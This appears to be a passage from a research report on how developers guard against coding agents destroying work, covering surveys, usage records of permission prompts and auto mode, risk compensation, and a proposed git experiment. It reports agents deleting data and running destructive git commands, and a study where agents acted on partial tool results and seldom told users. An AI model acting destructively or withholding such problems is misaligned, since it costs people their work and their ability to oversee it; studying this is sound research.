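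To see whether developers who give an agent more freedom protect themselves in other ways, Wu and colleagues asked respondents to rate how independently their agents worked in 11 activities, such as testing and planning, and compared the ratings with respondents' use of safeguards. The most common safeguards were requiring approval or a warning before risky actions (63%), restricting the agent's access (53%) and having a person review high-risk changes (50%). Only 20% logged or audited what their agents did.

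None of the 110 combinations of activity and safeguard showed a significant link between autonomy and the safeguard. Greater autonomy went with more approval without close review in 48 of 77 combinations of activity and action type. With about 200 respondents, the survey could have missed weak links to safeguards, but it showed no sign of a strong one.

The paper reports no question about git. A developer who commits before every task and then lets the agent run freely could therefore look the same in these results as one with no protection. Useful questions would have been how often respondents commit before starting an agent, whether they push, and whether they back up files that git ignores.

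Developers who inspected diffs, the line-by-line lists of changes that git and many harnesses can show, were less likely to approve destructive commands without a close look. This may be because careful people check both diffs and commands, but the result doesn't support the idea that using such tools makes people careless about commands.

### Whether developers worry about lost work

Wu and colleagues asked an open-ended question about what would make respondents willing to give agents more autonomy, and sorted 175 answers into categories. Two thirds wanted agents to be more reliable. Only 34 answers, or 19%, asked for ways to limit or undo the damage from mistakes, such as rollback, checkpoints and sandboxes. One respondent would grant more autonomy if "every change could be cleanly reverted when something goes wrong".

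Those respondents evidently don't take reversibility for granted. The other 81% are harder to interpret. Some may have left out undo because they have relied on git for years, others because they have never thought about it or consider it less important than getting correct code in the first place. Only 8 of 97 respondents mentioned undo when asked for the one thing they would fix or add.

Experienced developers said little about lost data a year earlier either. For *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control*, Huang, Reyna and colleagues (2025) watched 13 developers work with agents for 45 minutes each and interviewed them, then surveyed 99 others. All had at least three years of professional experience. Many of the questions were open-ended, and respondents wrote about correct, readable code and about agents that changed more than the developer had asked. Lost data isn't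 among the themes in the paper.

The researchers cite only four of the 112 participants as using version control to make rollbacks easier. Far more must have used git, but it is so ordinary in professional work that few people would think to mention it. The developers also relied heavily on checking, and nine of the 13 whom the researchers watched reviewed every change the agent made. The developers may have felt little need for undo because they caught mistakes early.

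One survey respondent warned that an agent can get stuck and "do bad things" when it has to split many changes in a working directory into smaller commits. Most of the work is still uncommitted at that point, so a careless reset would destroy it. Agents have caused similar losses with git commands.

Shukla, Feng and Wang (2026), in *Hedwig*, surveyed 21 people who use coding agents, nearly all with at least eight years of programming experience. Their leading concerns were:

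- subtle bugs that pass review (13 of 21)
- losing their own understanding of the code (12)
- security flaws (10)
- agents working from outdated or wrong information (9)

The paper doesn't list all the options, so it's unclear whether respondents could choose lost data. Git only partly addresses the most common worry. It can reverse a bad commit and help find which commit introduced a bug, but only after somebody has noticed the bug.

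Shukla and colleagues used the survey to design Hedwig, a coding agent that learns from a developer's past decisions when to ask before acting. It considers 13 properties of each proposed action, including the size of the change and how often the developer has rejected similar ones. The researchers acknowledge that it doesn't yet consider whether a change is reversible. Hedwig therefore has no direct way to distinguish an edit to a committed file from one to a file that exists nowhere else.

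They had considered data loss. For one test, they wrote instructions from an imaginary developer who lets agents do almost anything but still wants them to ask before changing how the program stores data if the change could cause data loss.

### What Anthropic's usage records show

Survey answers depend on what people remember and are willing to admit. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) instead uses records of real Claude Code sessions. People with fewer than 50 sessions used automatic approval for every action in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% among people with around 750 sessions.

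Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with around 10 sessions. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops. Anthropic takes this as a sign that experienced users watch the work and step in when something goes wrong. Interrupting works well when the agent is taking a wrong approach, but `git reset --hard` usually finishes before anyone can stop it.

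The records don't show why people switched. They may have come to trust the model, the harness's checkpoints or git, or they may have grown tired of prompts. The frequent users may also have differed from other users from the start. The figures cover only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by publication must have averaged about five a day.

Anthropic also examined a sample of 998,481 agent tool calls and found that calls that appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer, made up 0.8%. The sample came from the company's public API, which other companies use to build their own products, not from Claude Code sessions. Nearly half of the calls were for software engineering. Claude rated each call from its context, which may not show whether anybody had committed a file before the agent deleted it.

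A small share of actions can still affect many sessions. If every call had an independent 0.8% chance of being irreversible, a session with 100 calls would have a 55% chance of containing at least one. But irreversible calls probably cluster in certain products, so the actual figure for coding sessions could be much lower. Many irreversible actions are also what the user wanted.

Newer records suggest people rarely refuse a command. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of permission prompts, and 25% of interactive sessions start with the prompts switched off. But users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, so they are more critical when judging a whole approach.

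Anthropic published these figures to support making auto mode the default for new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans from 14 August 2026, unless the user or an administrator had chosen another setting. Before a command such as `git reset --hard`, auto mode's built-in check receives the repository's git status, which shows what uncommitted work the command would discard. But the ordinary output of `git status` doesn't list ignored files, so it wouldn't show that `git clean -fdx` would delete an ignored `.env` file.

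The change makes later data harder to interpret, because a session without prompts may now reflect the default rather than the user's choice. It also affects the survey by Wu and colleagues, which asked respondents in August and September about the past month. Some Claude Code users who answered had probably moved to auto mode only weeks earlier.

### Does a safety net make developers careless?

Risk compensation means taking more risk because one feels protected. The usual example is a driver who goes faster because of a seat belt, though researchers have long debated the effect. *Protecting the System, Stranding the User* (2026) applies the idea to AI agents and argues that easy, reliable undo gives system designers less reason to prevent mistakes. It proposes that a rollback leave a permanent mark on the reputation of the agent that caused it. The argument is plausible, but the paper offers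 no data on how users behave.

The paper also discusses moral hazard, where somebody takes more risk because another person will bear the consequences. A developer who loses their own notes bears the loss alone, but the deleted database at PocketOS also harmed car rental firms and their customers.

Risk compensation is sometimes reasonable. A developer who commits everything and then lets an agent attempt a drastic rewrite is using git well, because they lose little more than time if the attempt fails. Risk compensation becomes harmful when developers extend their confidence in git to things git doesn't protect, such as a database it ignores or a live server.

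In the surveys and usage records, experienced users give agents more freedom, and developers who grant more freedom don't report more safeguards. This pattern is consistent with risk compensation, but it would also appear if developers had learned that their agents seldom make serious mistakes, or if they had stopped reading permission prompts.

The evidence that people stop reading permission prompts is better. Anthropic commissioned a study of 1,053 paid testers, who worked on coding tasks in a prepared environment. In each session, the text of one permission prompt was replaced with a clearly dangerous command. 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Habituation, which means paying less attention to something that keeps repeating, explains the drop better than a feeling of being better protected. That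 feeling is an unlikely cause because Anthropic describes no new protection during the session. The testers also weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a developer at work.

Another finding fits poorly with risk compensation, which predicts that developers take more care when they perceive more danger. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, developers who knew of agent incidents reviewed commands less closely than those who didn't, even after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. Respondents who were more concerned about risks didn't use more safeguards either. However, the survey took place at a single point in time, so some respondents may have learned about incidents by causing one.

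AI agents sometimes act more often when an action is reversible. *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (2026) tested whether agents would act after a tool had shown them only part of its results, then repeated three versions of the test with an action that the user could undo. In one version, four of the 13 agents acted more often when the action could be undone, by 21 to 44 percentage points. In another, three did, by 29 to 38 points. Most of the agents that acted seldom told the user about the problem. The results don't cover developers, but the method would suit a study of them because it changed only whether the action was reversible.

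### An experiment for git

A test of risk compensation with git would have to change how protected people feel without changing how protected they are. Suppose a harness quietly commits the project before every agent turn, for all participants. The researchers then divide the participants at random into three groups and vary only what they read at the start:

| Group | What participants read about undo |
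|---|---|
| Uninformed | nothing |
| Reassured | git can undo the agent's changes |
| Fully informed | git can undo changes to committed files, but not to ignored files or outside databases |

Participants also need work they would mind losing. They could spend the first half hour editing code, filling in a settings file that git ignores and typing orders into a database on another server. They would earn a bonus for whatever survives the session. The agent then carries out routine tasks and asks for permission as usual.

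Each participant would see three dangerous prompts among the routine ones: `git reset --hard`, `git clean -fdx` and a command that empties the database. The harness would intercept all three, so nothing would be lost. The automatic commit would protect against the reset but not the other two. To separate the effect from habituation, the researchers would randomize the order of the three prompts and show every group the same number of routine prompts before them.

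If the reassured group approves more resets but is just as careful with the other commands, it is relying on git sensibly. If it approves more of all three, it is also relying on git for things git can't restore. Comparing it with the fully informed group would show whether one sentence about git's limits is enough to correct this.

If 13.6% of the uninformed group refused a dangerous command, as in the study of paid testers, the study would need about 480 people per group to detect a fall to 8%, with the conventional 80% power and 5% significance level. A low refusal rate in the uninformed group also leaves little room for people to become more careless. Placing the dangerous prompts early and giving participants work they care about should raise that rate.

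The same study could also measure the belief. After the session, the researchers would describe an edited tracked file, an ignored settings file and a dropped database column, and ask which of them git could restore. Questions beforehand would draw attention to undo and spoil the comparison. Asking about specific cases is better than asking whether people agree that "git can undo anything", because many who agree will be thinking only of committed files. Putting the same three questions in an ordinary developer survey would take little effort and would give the first estimate of how many developers hold the broad belief.
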